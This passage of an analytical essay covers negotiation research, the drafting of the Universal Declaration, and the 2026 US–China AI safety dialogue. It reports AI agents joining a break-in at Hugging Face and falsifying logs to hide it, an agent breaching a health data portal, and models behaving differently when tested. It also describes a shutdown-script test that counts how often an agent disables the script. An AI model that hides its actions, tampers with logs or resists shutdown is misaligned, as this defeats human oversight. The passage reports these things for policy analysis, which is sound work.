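Projection is one likely cause. Pietroni and colleagues (2008) explain that negotiators who lack information about the other side tend to assume it wants the same things and values them the same way. Bottom and Paese (1997), in *False Consensus, Stereotypic Cues, and the Perception of Integrative Potential in Negotiation*, trace this to the process behind the false consensus effect. When they gave negotiators a stereotype of the other party, the negotiators expected room for a trade and reached efficient deals very quickly. Even when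 the stereotype was wrong, their deals were no less efficient than those of negotiators given none.

That result suggests that even a crude stereotype of the other side can help if it prompts a negotiator to consider that they may want something different. But the people in the experiment could easily correct a false impression as they talked. A ministry that has spent years planning around a false impression of a rival will find it harder to change course.

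Later experiments have cast doubt on how much these misjudgments matter. After role-played negotiations, people mostly guessed that the other side had gained about as much as they had, and accurate guessers did little better for themselves than inaccurate ones. The guesses are compatible with Thompson and Hastie's finding about how people begin negotiations, because people had had time to learn during the talks. The weak link between accuracy and success is harder to reconcile with the earlier work.

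### Bargaining between cultures

Negotiators from different cultures often have different priorities, which ought to give them more to trade. Brett and Crotty (2007) make this point in *Culture and Negotiation*, but they also describe several experiments in which mixed pairs did worse.

The best-known study, Brett and Okumura's *Inter and Intra-Cultural Negotiation* (1998), compared 30 negotiations between an American and a Japanese participant with 47 between Americans and 18 between Japanese. The mixed pairs achieved lower joint gains than either other group. They understood less about each other's priorities and were less likely to see the value of an issue on which they agreed. Even when they had information about priorities, they were less able to use it to reach a better deal.

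A 2001 follow-up study by Wendi Adair, Okumura and Brett suggests why. Americans mostly asked about priorities directly and answered when asked. Japanese negotiators tended to infer the other side's priorities from the pattern of its offers. If someone kept returning to delivery dates, for instance, that showed delivery dates mattered to them. Both methods worked well when the negotiators came from the same country. In mixed pairs, the Japanese adapted by sharing information more directly, but the Americans still failed to understand Japanese priorities. Brett and Crotty report that these pairs again achieved lower joint gains.

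The two sides may also have had different ideas of a good result. In another experiment that Brett and Crotty describe, researchers told American and Hong Kong Chinese negotiators to be cooperative. The Americans took this to mean maximising the joint gain, while the Hong Kong participants took it to mean aiming for equality. In the example of A and B, someone who wants equality could stop at 5 points each without looking for the deal that gives both 8.

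All these experiments were simulations, and language may explain part of the gap. Mixed pairs also don't always do worse than both same-country groups. In a small study of Mexicans and Norwegians, the Norwegian pairs found better joint deals than the Mexican pairs, and the six mixed pairs did about as well as the Mexican pairs. Diplomats also have months to learn what participants had to discover in one session.

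Governments with different values have reached agreements by trading concessions. In the Helsinki Final Act of 1975, the Soviet Union got what it most wanted, a Western declaration that Europe's post-war borders were inviolable. Western governments got commitments on human rights and on contact between people in the two blocs. Soviet leaders seem to have thought these commitments would constrain them little, since the Act also forbade interference in a state's internal affairs. But dissidents in Moscow and Prague soon founded groups that pressed their governments to honour them. The trade was possible because the two sides valued its parts differently, and because the Soviet side misjudged how much its commitments would constrain it.

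### When an offer of payment offends

Trading works badly when one side thinks what it would give up is not for sale. Psychologists call a value "sacred", whether or not it is religious, if people refuse to exchange it for money or other material benefits, however large.

Ginges, Atran and colleagues (2007), in *Sacred bounds on rational resolution of violent political conflict*, tested how people respond to offers of payment for compromise. They surveyed 601 Jewish settlers in the West Bank and Gaza, 535 Palestinian refugees and 719 Palestinian students, and first identified those who rejected any compromise on an issue, whatever the benefit to their people. This group included 46% of the settlers, who refused to give up part of the "Land of Israel", and roughly 80% of the refugees, who refused to compromise on their right to return to the homes their families had lost.

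The researchers then gave each participant one of three versions of a peace deal. In one set for settlers, the basic version required Israel to give up 99% of the West Bank in exchange for peace and two states. The second added $1 billion a year from the United States to Israel for 100 years. The third had no payment, but the Palestinians would give up their claim to a right of return, which was sacred to them.

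Participants who opposed the deal but did not treat the issue as sacred opposed it less when it included a material benefit, as an economist would expect. The same benefit made those who held the issue sacred angrier and more supportive of violent resistance. They softened when the other side made a painful symbolic concession. Among students who held the issue sacred, for instance, the odds of intense anger and disgust fell by about half. Ginges and colleagues found that these concessions did not make people more confident that the deal would work, so people probably softened for moral reasons rather than through calculation.

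The deals were hypothetical, and people who are less angry about a deal may still reject it. But some leaders described their positions similarly. Ghazi Hamad, a spokesman for the Hamas-led government, said in 2006 that Israel should first apologise for the Palestinians' "tragedy in 1948", and then the two sides could discuss the right of return. Isaac Ben Israel, a former Israeli general, said Israel could deal with Hamas once it felt Hamas had recognised its right to exist as a Jewish state. *Reframing Sacred Values*, which also draws on interviews with leaders in the conflict, suggests that changing how each side frames a dispute could help resolve such deadlocks.

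People can treat a technology as sacred too. In 2010, psychologists asked 1,418 Iranians online about their country's nuclear energy programme, and 14% said Iran should not stop it however great the benefits. This minority approved less of a deal to end the programme when it came with $40 billion or a threat of new sanctions. But among 579 people asked about nuclear weapons instead, payments and threats had no such effect, although 13% ruled out any compromise. So an offer does not always backfire with people who refuse to bargain in a survey. The respondents were mostly young, male and highly educated, so they don't represent Iranians as a whole.

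In technology talks, an offer of market access in return for deleting a human rights clause might insult a European negotiator, and an offer to buy a concession on sovereignty might insult a Chinese one. Each might respond better if the other side also gave up something that mattered to it morally. But negotiators have a reason to call a value sacred when they only want a better offer, and how they react to one may show whether they meant it. They can also be right to refuse, since the people who would lose their rights under a deal are often not the ones who would receive what is offered in return.

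### How the Universal Declaration was written

In the other method, no one has to trade away a value. The parties agree on a rule and leave each other free to justify it as they like. The most famous example is the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, which the United Nations General Assembly adopted on 10 December 1948.

Eleanor Roosevelt chaired the commission that prepared the Universal Declaration of Human Rights. Her vice-chairman was Peng Chun Chang, a Chinese philosopher and diplomat with a doctorate from Columbia University. In early 1947 she invited him to tea with Charles Malik, a Lebanese philosopher, and John Humphrey, the Canadian official who would write the first draft. The two philosophers began to argue. Malik appealed to Thomas Aquinas. Chang thought the declaration should reflect more than Western ideas and suggested that Humphrey's staff spend a few months studying Confucianism.

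Chang had the most influence on Article 1. An early draft described people as endowed with reason. He wanted to add the Confucian idea of *ren*, which he explained as awareness of other people as fellow human beings. The drafters added "conscience", which many scholars consider a poor translation because it suggests private moral judgement. The article also says that people should act towards one another "in a spirit of brotherhood", which is closer to Chang's idea.

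Chang also helped keep contested wording out of the declaration. In the autumn of 1948 Brazil proposed stating that people were created in the image of God. Chang replied that China had a large share of the world's population and ideals different from those of the Christian West, yet he had not proposed including them. Brazil withdrew its proposal. Chang also supported removing the phrase "by nature". He argued that without it, believers could still find God in the opening words and others could accept the text too.

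Chang argued from Confucius and Malik from Aquinas, and neither had persuaded the other. Both could support the article because it did not say where human dignity comes from.

The UN General Assembly adopted the Universal Declaration of Human Rights in 1948 by 48 votes to none, with eight abstentions. The Soviet Union and five allies abstained, as did Saudi Arabia and South Africa, which was introducing apartheid. The Saudi delegate objected to the right to change one's religion. Muhammad Zafrulla Khan, the foreign minister of Pakistan, defended that right by citing the Quran. The two governments both appealed to Islam but reached opposite conclusions, so nobody could have predicted their votes from their religion alone.

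The result is weak evidence of what most people in the world thought, because much of Africa and Asia was still under colonial rule and the UN had only 58 members. The American Anthropological Association had warned in 1947 against a declaration based only on values from Western Europe and America. The drafting record shows more varied influences, including Latin American proposals on social rights, but not what people in the colonies would have said.

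### Maritain's explanation

The French philosopher Jacques Maritain gave the classic account of how people can agree without sharing values. In 1947 UNESCO asked scholars and public figures in many countries about the basis of human rights. Maritain later recalled that someone at a UNESCO meeting expressed surprise that people with violently opposed ideologies had agreed on a list of rights. Those people replied that they agreed about the rights "on condition that no one asks us why".

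Maritain, a Catholic, was convinced that his own justification was the true one, but he thought people could act together without all accepting it. His view therefore does not require relativism, and it suits people who believe their values are universal in scope but know that others don't share their reasons.

The UNESCO survey is weak evidence of worldwide agreement. The anthropologist Mark Goodale, who published a collection of the replies in 2018, found that most came from Western Europe and North America. The UN commission also declined to circulate UNESCO's report. The negotiations over the text are better evidence for Maritain's account, because delegates with different philosophies had to agree on specific wording.

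Maritain also saw a limit to this kind of agreement. People who accept the same list of rights may still disagree about which right should give way when two conflict. He thought they would have to refer to some higher value to settle that, and they might disagree about what that value is.

### Different kinds of agreement

Philosophers and lawyers have since named several kinds of agreement between people who disagree. The American philosopher John Rawls described two of them in the 1980s. A modus vivendi is an agreement that the parties keep only while the balance of power or interest makes it worth keeping. In an overlapping consensus, the parties support the same principles, each for its own moral reasons.

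Rawls's example was religious toleration. In the sixteenth century, many European Catholics and Protestants thought that a ruler should uphold the true faith. They tolerated each other only where neither side could win, which was a modus vivendi. Later, many believers came to think that forced faith was worthless, while secular liberals supported toleration out of respect for individual freedom. Once both groups thought toleration was right, they had an overlapping consensus. Rawls's test was whether a group would still support toleration if it became strong enough to stop tolerating the others.

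Rawls developed the idea for citizens of a single democracy, who share courts and a constitution. In *The Law of Peoples* (1999), he expected less agreement between countries. He thought "decent" non-liberal societies could accept a short list of human rights, such as freedom from slavery, without accepting liberal democracy.

The Canadian philosopher Charles Taylor applied a similar idea to human rights in Asia. He described an "unforced consensus", in which people accept the same norms of conduct but justify them differently. In Thailand, for example, reformist Buddhists could support human rights because they believe in non-violence and think each person must seek their own enlightenment. They would not need the Western picture of an individual who holds claims against society. Taylor also thought that countries could protect the shared norms through different legal forms.

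Taylor thought agreeing on norms was only a start. People who find each other's reasons strange may suspect that the agreement is insincere, and they will struggle to settle new questions together. He hoped they would come to understand each other's reasons and perhaps be changed by them. His approach is more demanding than Maritain's because people eventually have to ask each other why they accept the norms.

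In 1995, the American legal scholar Cass Sunstein described incompletely theorised agreements, in which people agree on a particular rule or outcome without settling the reasons for it. Judges, for example, often agree on who should win a case although they disagree about what justice is. Rawls looked for general principles that people could share, but Sunstein advised people who disagree about principles to turn to something more specific. Two people may never agree on why nature matters, but they can agree to ban the hunting of a particular whale.

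| Kind of agreement | What the parties agree on | Why they keep it |
|---|---|---|
| Modus vivendi | Terms that suit the present balance | Each expects to lose by leaving |
| Overlapping consensus | Principles | Each thinks them right for its own moral reasons |
| Unforced consensus | Norms of conduct, possibly in different legal forms | Each has its own justification and may learn from the others' |
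| Incompletely theorised agreement | A particular rule or outcome | Left open |

The categories overlap because Sunstein's term describes how much the parties have settled, while Rawls's two terms describe their motives. A ban on releasing a dangerous AI model could be both an incompletely theorised agreement and a modus vivendi, if each government keeps to it only out of fear of the other. Outsiders may not be able to tell why the governments comply, because the text of the ban would be the same whatever their motives.

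### Proposals for AI

The philosopher Iason Gabriel brought Rawls's idea into the debate on AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems act in line with human intentions or values. In *Artificial Intelligence, Values and Alignment* (2020), he argues that developers should look for principles for AI that people with different values could accept as fair, rather than look for the true moral theory and build it into machines. Even if somebody found that theory, reasonable people would still disagree, and developers would be imposing it on them.

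He considers human rights the most promising candidate for a global overlapping consensus, because people have defended them from African, Islamic, Western and Confucian traditions. But he sees a trade-off. Negative rights, such as the right not to be attacked, have wide support but give an AI system little guidance about what it should do. Positive rights, such as a right to health care, give more guidance but have less support. Also, human rights mainly govern how states treat individuals, so someone has to work out what these rights require of an AI system.

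Other papers have taken up the proposal. *Negative Human Rights as a Basis for Long-term AI Safety and Regulation* (2022) accepts the narrower list, on the grounds that countries with different religious and political foundations already protect many of the same basic rights. *A Human Rights-Based Approach to Responsible AI* (2022) treats human rights as a baseline to which communities can add. It notes that people have claimed these rights in settings as different as indigenous movements and the Arab Spring. Such claims are better evidence of popular acceptance than a government's signature, but they do not show that the people making them agreed on what the rights mean.

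Gabriel is cautious about claims that an overlapping consensus on AI ethics already exists. Shared words such as "fairness" may be "placeholders" that hide disagreement. Parties to an overlapping consensus can accept a principle for different reasons, but they have to agree on roughly what it requires. Gabriel concludes that talk of consensus "may be premature" until the principles come from a truly intercultural process, give concrete guidance and keep people's support after people have seen them in practice.

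Gabriel also discusses ways to choose principles when people don't already agree. In Rawls's thought experiment of the "veil of ignorance", people choose rules without knowing their own beliefs or place in society. Gabriel thinks they would probably want AI to be safe, and he suggests more tentatively that they would want it to leave opportunities for human control. This argument concerns whether a principle can be justified to everyone, not whether anyone has accepted it.

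The parties could also vote, but voting can fail to produce an answer. Suppose one government ranks openness first, then security, then development. A second ranks security first, then development, then openness, and a third ranks development first, then openness, then security. By two votes to one, openness beats security, security beats development, and development beats openness, so whichever aim they choose, a majority will prefer another.

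Averaging people's values can produce a view that nobody holds. If half of a population rates a practice 1 out of 10 and the other half rates it 9, the average is 5. *Justice After Identity* (2026) warns that an AI model's single moderate answer can hide clusters of incompatible values in the same way. In *Positive Alignment*, Laukkonen, Krier and colleagues (2026) would rather let communities adapt AI systems to their own ideas of a good life, with many centres of oversight. People would then need to agree on less, but they would still need to agree on some things, because the proposal also calls for every system to remain safe and cooperative.

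Stix and Maas (2021), in *Bridging the Gap*, applied Sunstein's idea to a dispute between AI policy researchers who concentrated on present harms, such as biased algorithms, and those who concentrated on the long-term dangers of much more capable systems. Stix and Maas argued that both groups could support the same policies on several subjects, including military AI, disinformation and caution in publishing research that others could misuse. One researcher might want such caution because criminals could exploit the work now, and another because the work might hasten the arrival of dangerous systems.

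Stix and Maas recommend this approach when a disagreement is unlikely to end soon and the practical problem is urgent. Both conditions are open to dispute. A researcher who thinks there is plenty of time may prefer to continue the argument, and she could be right. Stix and Maas admit that a quick agreement on one policy could end a discussion that would have led both sides to a better policy.

Their case concerned researchers who mostly worked in similar institutions and all wanted responsible AI. Governments that suspect each other of seeking military advantage have less in common, so the method may work less well between them. ÓhÉigeartaigh and colleagues were still optimistic that cultures could agree on practical AI rules without sharing principles, and the Universal Declaration partly supports their optimism.

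### When power shifts

A government's reasons for accepting a rule matter most when the rule stops serving its interests. As a rough model, a government keeps to an agreement as long as:

benefit of the agreement + weight it gives to the principle > gain from leaving

Moral commitment makes a government more likely to keep an agreement when its interests change, but doesn't guarantee that it will. Suppose an agreement is worth 3 points to a government and leaving is worth 1, so it stays. Then its companies take the lead in AI, and the value of leaving rises to 5. A government that cared only about its interests would leave. One that also gave the principle behind the agreement a weight of 4 would stay, because staying would be worth 7 in total, but it would leave if the value of leaving rose to 8.

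A modus vivendi can collapse when one side becomes too weak to defend it, as happened to French Protestants. In 1598, after decades of religious war, Henry IV issued the Edict of Nantes, which granted them freedom of worship in many places and control of fortified towns. The crown took away their military strength in the 1620s. In 1685 Louis XIV, who no longer had much to fear from them, revoked the edict, and well over 100,000 Protestants fled the country.

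Still, the edict had lasted 87 years. A modus vivendi can last a long time if the balance behind it holds, and people may come to value the peace for its own sake. The ABM Treaty lasted 30 years, although scholars still dispute whether Soviet leaders ever accepted the theory behind it. Even a few years of restraint could be useful for a technology that changes as quickly as AI. But the balance may also shift more quickly, so governments that rely on a modus vivendi need to check often whether each side still gains from it.

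A shared moral principle does not guarantee good behaviour either. Many governments that voted for the Universal Declaration of Human Rights went on to torture prisoners. They may never have meant what they voted for, or they may have meant it but given it too little weight. Inspection helps in both cases, because it lets the other parties respond to what a government does without judging its sincerity.

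### When a vague term meets a hard case

An agreement can also fail while the balance of power stays the same, because the parties discover they never agreed on what it meant. Suppose A and B require companies to report any "serious loss of control" over an AI system. An AI agent then leaves its test environment, copies a file from another computer and stops. A supported the rule because it thinks the public has a right to know about such failures, so it expects a report. B supported it to prevent damage, and there was none, so B sees no need for a report. Both are applying the rule sincerely, but each may think the other is cheating.

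People normally use the purpose of a rule to decide what it covers, so parties that leave the purpose open also leave some cases undecided. Stix and Maas call such agreements "brittle" because nobody knows in advance which question will break them. They consider it even worse to agree only on a vague principle, such as responsible AI development, because this hides the disagreement without producing a policy. They would prefer the parties to agree on something more like a certification scheme with named safety tests.

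The Universal Declaration was general and not legally binding, so governments could agree to it while avoiding many hard cases and postponing their disagreements about which rights matter most. Those disagreements returned during the drafting of binding treaties, which took until 1966. Governments split the rights between two covenants, the first civil and political, the second economic, social and cultural. The right to change one's religion became a freedom "to have or to adopt" a religion, wording that more governments could accept. The United States has ratified only the first covenant, and China only the second, although it signed the first in 1998.

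Precise wording also has a drawback, because a list of named dangers will miss new ones. The Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993 deals with this by combining a general ban on using toxic chemicals as weapons with lists of specific chemicals that inspectors monitor. The lists did not include the Novichok nerve agents, one of which poisoned a former Russian spy and his daughter in the English city of Salisbury in 2018. Britain blamed Russia, which denied it. The next year the convention's members, including both countries, agreed by consensus to add Novichok agents to the lists. The convention allowed them to do this even though they still disagreed about who had carried out the attack.

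## Which parts of AI safety cooperation need shared values?

The Chemical Weapons Convention could cover Novichok agents without much agreement among its members about values. No member wanted the others to have nerve agents, inspectors could look for the chemicals, and chemists can identify a compound without making a moral judgement. Few AI safety proposals have all three advantages. Some still need very little agreement about values, but others cannot work without it.

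### Three tests for a proposed rule

Negotiators can ask three questions about any rule:

1. Would each side want it whatever the other's values?
2. Can each side check that the other complies without trusting its motives?
3. Can people apply its key terms without making a value judgement?

The question about terms concerns how people apply a rule once they have chosen it. Legislators who set a speed limit have to weigh time against lives, and may weigh them differently. Once they settle on 50 kilometres an hour, a police officer needs only a radar gun to enforce it. A rule against "reckless" driving leaves the weighing to each officer. Governments with different values can bargain over a number once, but they will disagree again every time they apply a word like "reckless".

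A rule can also survive weak inspection if nobody gains much by breaking it. Cheating does not pay when:

chance of detection > gain from cheating ÷ loss if detected

Suppose a government would gain 6 points by cheating and lose 20 if its rival found out. It will comply if the chance of detection is above 30%. If it agrees with the purpose of the rule, cheating might be worth only 2 points to it, and any chance above 10% would be enough. Agreements can therefore work without shared values, but they need stronger inspection than agreements between governments that share them.

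### An incident channel

An incident channel lets one government warn another about an AI accident or ask about one. The American state broadcaster VOA reports that nearly 700 agents built with OpenAI's models took part in a break-in at Hugging Face and tried to hide their activity by falsifying logs. Australia later said that an OpenAI agent had breached a government health data portal.

If an American AI agent accidentally got into a Chinese hospital's computers, both governments would want Chinese officials to know it was an accident, regardless of what they thought of each other's political systems. But the researcher Christopher LaRoche, quoted in The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, finds it unclear how either government would assure the other that no deliberate attack was under way.

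A bare assurance is worth little, because an attacker would give it too. Suppose Chinese officials think an accident and an attack equally likely, and expect Washington to plead accident after 95% of accidents and 80% of attacks. Once they hear the plea, the probability of an accident is:

0.95 ÷ (0.95 + 0.80) = 54%

Now suppose Washington also sends the agent's instructions and a record of the agent's actions, and could produce convincing records after 90% of accidents but only 10% of attacks. The probability that this was an accident rises to 0.90 ÷ (0.90 + 0.10), or 90%. The Chinese officials need to believe that the records are hard to forge, but not that the Americans are honest. The Hugging Face case complicates this, because an honest government could pass on logs that the agents had altered.

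Records don't help with incidents that a government keeps secret, and a government will have reasons for secrecy because reporting an incident may reveal what its companies' systems can do. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told VOA that the channel's durability would depend on how the two sides protect sensitive information.

Experts also disagree about what counts as an "incident". Triolo suggests that an agent's unauthorised access to websites or other internet resources in either country might trigger a warning. Kyle Chan of Brookings expects the two sides to focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. His colleague Melanie Sisson also includes deliberate attacks that use AI. An agent that entered a government database and left without doing damage would qualify under Triolo's definition but not under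 Chan's.

None of these definitions requires a shared morality. Anyone can establish whether a hospital closed, and the two governments could replace "serious" with a number of hours. But Chinese officials might also want to report foreign models that spread messages they regard as a threat to political security, which is part of *anquan*. American officials would call many of those messages free speech, and setting a number of hours would not resolve that disagreement.

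### Human control of nuclear launch

Joe Biden and Xi Jinping met in Lima in November 2024 and affirmed the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Fudan University's *Xi-Trump Meeting Recalibrates China–U.S. AI Competition and Cooperation* (2026) treats this as a milestone because many observers took it to mean that talks on AI could extend to strategic weapons.

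The American and Chinese governments would each want the other to keep its promise of human control over nuclear weapons, even if they despised everything else about each other. A machine that mistakes a flock of birds for a missile is as dangerous to the United States when China runs it as when the United States does. Neither government can check whether the other is keeping the promise, because neither will show a rival how it commands its nuclear forces.

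The promise may hold anyway, because a leader who lets software launch missiles gives up a power that leaders guard closely. The gain from cheating is therefore normally close to zero, and even a small chance of detection is enough to deter it. The main exception is a government that expects an attack to kill its leaders before they can respond. In the 1980s the Soviet Union built Perimeter, a system that could pass launch authority to a small crew in a bunker if sensors detected nuclear explosions and contact with the leadership failed. Its designers considered a fully automatic version but kept a human crew in the system.

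The terms are clear at the moment of launch, when a person either gives the order or doesn't, but less clear if that person has five minutes to decide and only a machine's warning to go on.

### Testing methods and training limits

Developers in both countries could use the same methods to test their own models. For example, they could give an agent a long task and access to a script that will shut it down, then count how often it disables the script. Each government would want the other's developers to catch this behaviour before release, since an agent that escapes in one country could reach computers in the other.

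The mathematics of such a test does not depend on culture. If an agent never disables the script in 300 runs, statisticians in Beijing and Boston will both calculate that it may still do so up to about 1% of the time. They divide 3 by the number of runs, which approximates the highest failure rate still plausible after no failures. They may disagree about whether 1% is low enough, but they can share the method without settling that.

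Other tests have values built into them. China requires public chatbots to uphold "core socialist values", while the American government wants the models it buys to be free from ideological bias. Neither government would learn much about safety from the other's test. Some tests are also risky to share. For example, questions that measure whether a model can help make a biological weapon could be useful to someone trying to make one. A government that shares a testing method also cannot be sure that its rival will use it on models the rival keeps private.

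A limit on training would be far more demanding. Suppose the two governments agreed that developers must halt any training run at 10²⁶ operations until the model had passed certain safety tests. A common estimate is:

operations = 6 × parameters × tokens

Parameters are the adjustable numbers inside a model, and tokens are the pieces of text it learns from. Training a model with 1 trillion parameters on 20 trillion tokens takes about 1.2 × 10²⁶ operations, so its developer would have to stop training early. Inspectors could make their own estimate from the hardware. For example, 50,000 chips that can each perform up to 10¹⁵ operations a second would carry out about 1.0 × 10²⁶ operations if they ran at 40% of that speed for 60 days.

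Engineers could apply this limit without making any value judgement, although computation is a crude measure of danger. Developers keep getting more ability out of less computation, so governments would have to revise the limit often. Checking compliance is possible in principle, but each country would have to let its rival's inspectors into its data centres or trust a device that reports what the chips are doing.

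Whether each side would want the limit depends partly on what it thinks of the other's values. A government that expects a rival to use a lead in AI decently can stop and accept the risk of falling behind. If it expects the rival to use that lead to dominate it, stopping looks much more dangerous, and it may race even though it fears losing control of its own systems. So the two sides need either some confidence in each other's intentions or inspections good enough to show that neither is pulling ahead.

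### Surveillance, persuasion and a machine's own values

Limits on surveillance are mostly promises that a government makes about its own citizens. The United States gains little security if Chinese police stop using facial recognition in Xinjiang, and China gains little if American police give it up. A foreign government would want these limits for their own sake only if it cared about the people being watched. Police can also hide how they use a system, and they will disagree with their critics about what counts as "legitimate" surveillance. China accepted UNESCO's recommendation against mass surveillance, but that solved neither problem.

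Countries can more easily agree on rules for AI persuasion when it crosses a border. Chinese officials fear foreign messages that weaken the Communist Party, and American officials fear foreign interference in elections. Both might accept a ban on secretly using AI to influence each other's public. They could define violations by who paid for the messages and whether the payer hid its role, which investigators can sometimes trace. A general ban on "manipulation" would be much harder to agree on, because people who disagree about politics also disagree about where argument ends and manipulation begins.

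The hardest proposal is a rule setting the values that a very capable AI system should act on. Each side's support would depend entirely on which values the rule contained. Developers also cannot reliably verify what a model will pursue, since some models behave differently when they notice a test. If the rule required a system to promote human welfare, governments would have to agree on what welfare is.

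Governments can put this question off while people still make the important decisions, but perhaps not for ever. In a November 2026 essay described in VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*, Meta's chief AI officer, Alexandr Wang, found it hard to imagine people keeping control of an AI system a thousand times more capable than they are. He opposed a "handover" of society to AI. If he is right about the difficulty, rules that keep people in control also give societies with different values more time before they have to choose a machine's values together, though such rules don't settle which people should be in control.

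| Proposal | Would each side want it whatever the other's values? | Can each side check it without trust? | Can people apply the terms without a value judgement? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incident channel | Yes | Partly: reports yes, silence no | Yes, if they list the events |
| Human control of nuclear launch | Yes | No, but there is little to gain by cheating | Mostly |
| Shared testing methods | Mostly | The method yes, its use no | Yes for specific behaviours |
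| Thresholds for halting training | Only with confidence in the other side or good inspection | Yes, with access to data centres | Yes for computation, less so for "dangerous" abilities |
| Limits on domestic surveillance and persuasion | No | Rarely | No |
| Values for a very capable system | No | Not with present methods | No |

### The US–China talks of 2026

The two governments have so far kept to subjects near the top of this table. They held their first official meeting on AI in Geneva in May 2024, but never scheduled a second after Donald Trump returned to office in 2025. The talks revived when Trump visited Beijing from 13 to 15 May 2026. According to Fudan University, Trump said he and Xi had discussed "possibly working together for guardrails", and China's foreign ministry confirmed on 19 May that the two governments would start a dialogue on AI.

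Scott Bessent, the US treasury secretary, said the aim of the talks was to keep the most capable models away from "non-state actors" such as criminals and terrorists. That aim needs no shared values, because both governments fear such people. But in an interview that Reuters reported, he also said that the United States would put "U.S. values" on AI models and "roll those out to the world". Fudan University's commentary interpreted this as an ambition to set norms for everyone else. Beijing still agreed to talk, but the remark gave Chinese readers a reason to distrust the purpose of the talks.

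Each side also credited its own strength for the other's willingness to talk. Bessent said that China was interested in guardrails because the United States was ahead. In July, Asia Times (2026) reported that Chinese state media and commentators thought Washington wanted talks because it feared losing the race. Neither explanation attributes the other government's interest to concern about accidents.

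In September, during trade negotiations in the United States, Bessent and the Chinese vice-premier He Lifeng led what China's commerce ministry called the first dialogue on AI (Global Times, *China, US hold first dialogue on AI*, 2026). Xi then made a state visit to Washington, and the two governments announced, in separate texts, a regular dialogue on "risks and benefits" and a bilateral channel for incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both texts, which describe these plans in nearly the same words, except that the White House wrote "Super Intelligence (SI)" where the Chinese government wrote "AI".

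The White House went further and said that the two sides had agreed to use the new name, according to Berkowitz's *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). Trump wrote that Xi, "like almost everyone else", seemed to like it. Mint's *US-China AI hotline* quotes the Chinese foreign ministry's reply that it "respects the US side's wording". The ministry kept using its own, as did Xinhua's *China, U.S. reach consensus on eight outcomes in Xi's visit* (2026). Trump may simply have been promoting his phrase, but his remark resembles the false consensus effect, in which people overestimate how many others share their preferences.

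The disagreement did little harm because both governments knew which technology they meant, but it could cause trouble in a binding text. Since Bostrom's book, researchers have used "superintelligence" for a system that far surpasses people at almost everything, and Chinese researchers use *chaoji zhineng* (超级智能) in the same sense. A lawyer who read "SI incident" that way could argue that an ordinary agent's break-in did not count as one.

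More importantly, neither government said what would count as an incident. American officials also limited what the talks could lead to. Michael Kratsios, Trump's science adviser, wrote that dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance" (quoted in Stan, 2026, *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*).

Bessent set out the American aims in a speech in New York on 10 November. According to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026), he wanted the dialogue to "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems", and he expected the two sides to exchange practices for testing models and keeping human judgement in command. He also said Americans should have "no illusions" about their differences with China, and that the two countries' interests would not always coincide. Unlike in his May remark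 about American values, he did not assume that China would come to share them.

Six days later the US Commerce Department restricted Chinese companies' remote access to advanced chips. China objected, but Xi still met Trump in Shenzhen on 19 November. Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026) reports that Xi said the two countries should guard against AI's safety risks and ensure that AI always remains under human control.

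Bessent described a more specific result in AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). He said the leaders agreed that people should be involved in "any military decisions" and that AI should not act on its own in "major military actions". Those are different rules, since most military decisions are minor. VOA reports that no written statement from the talks includes the agreement. The Chinese foreign ministry mentioned human control of AI but no limits on military systems, according to Centrum.cz's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus*. The article also raises the question of whether a commander would have to approve each strike or only the operation as a whole.

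This understanding is much weaker than the one on nuclear launch. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council told VOA that China's army has sought to use AI to make decisions faster than its adversaries. An army that benefits from speed has much to gain from taking people out of the process. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* notes that neither government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance.

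The next round of the AI dialogue was due on 27 November, according to *中美人工智慧對話 登場* in the Taiwanese newspaper United Daily News. Neither government seems to have announced by early December whether the round took place or what it produced. Three days before the scheduled date, the legal scholar Gilad Abiri (2026) proposed in *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* that the two countries next discuss what developers must do before releasing a system.

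Other experts expect less. Chris McGuire, a former American national security official, thinks the September results may be close to the most the relationship can support. Sam Bresnick of Georgetown University thinks the realistic goal is for each country to learn how the other sees the risks and what it can do at home to reduce them. That would require no shared values and hardly any shared rules. It could prevent a panic, but it would not stop a developer in either country from taking a risk that both governments understood.

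The record fits the three tests, but it also fits the simpler explanation that rivals agree first on whatever requires the smallest concessions. An incident channel requires little of either side, and the promise about nuclear launch commits both leaders only to what they would have done anyway. A better test of the role of values would be a rule that requires both sides to give something up but needs no moral agreement, such as inspections of data centres. If the two governments rejected such a rule, differences in values would be a poor explanation.

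### What researchers have agreed

Scientists have gone further than governments, partly because their proposals are not binding. The International Dialogues on AI Safety bring together senior researchers from China and Western countries, including the Canadian Yoshua Bengio and the Chinese computer scientist Andrew Yao. At a meeting in Beijing in March 2024, participants proposed "red lines" that no AI system should cross. One was that a system should not copy or improve itself without explicit human approval and help. Others concerned weapons of mass destruction, serious cyberattacks and systems that deceive their designers or regulators.

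Some of these red lines require more judgement than others. An engineer can tell whether a model copied itself and whether anyone approved the copying. The participants also wanted to forbid actions that "unduly" increase a system's power and influence. A trading program that makes its owner rich has gained influence, and people with different views of markets will disagree about whether that is undue.

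The Singapore Consensus is a list of research priorities from an April 2025 conference of more than 100 people from 11 countries. It divides the work into assessing risks, building trustworthy systems, and monitoring and controlling systems after release. It argues that competitors can share some safety research out of self-interest, as aircraft manufacturers share information about accidents. The document largely leaves out policy, which made agreement easier.

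Both efforts show that Chinese and Western specialists can describe the same dangers in shared terms. They are weaker evidence that governments can do the same, because the organisers invited people who already cared about the subject. Still, governments need such people to write the definitions, and the Soviet Union absorbed some American ideas about arms control through similar contacts.

### What negotiators can do differently

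A negotiator who stops assuming that others share her values will define terms before bargaining over rules. Liu Chong of CICIR, a think tank linked to China's Ministry of State Security, has proposed that China and the United States develop common terms for AI risks. American and Chinese experts convened by Brookings and Tsinghua University have already worked on a joint glossary of AI terms.

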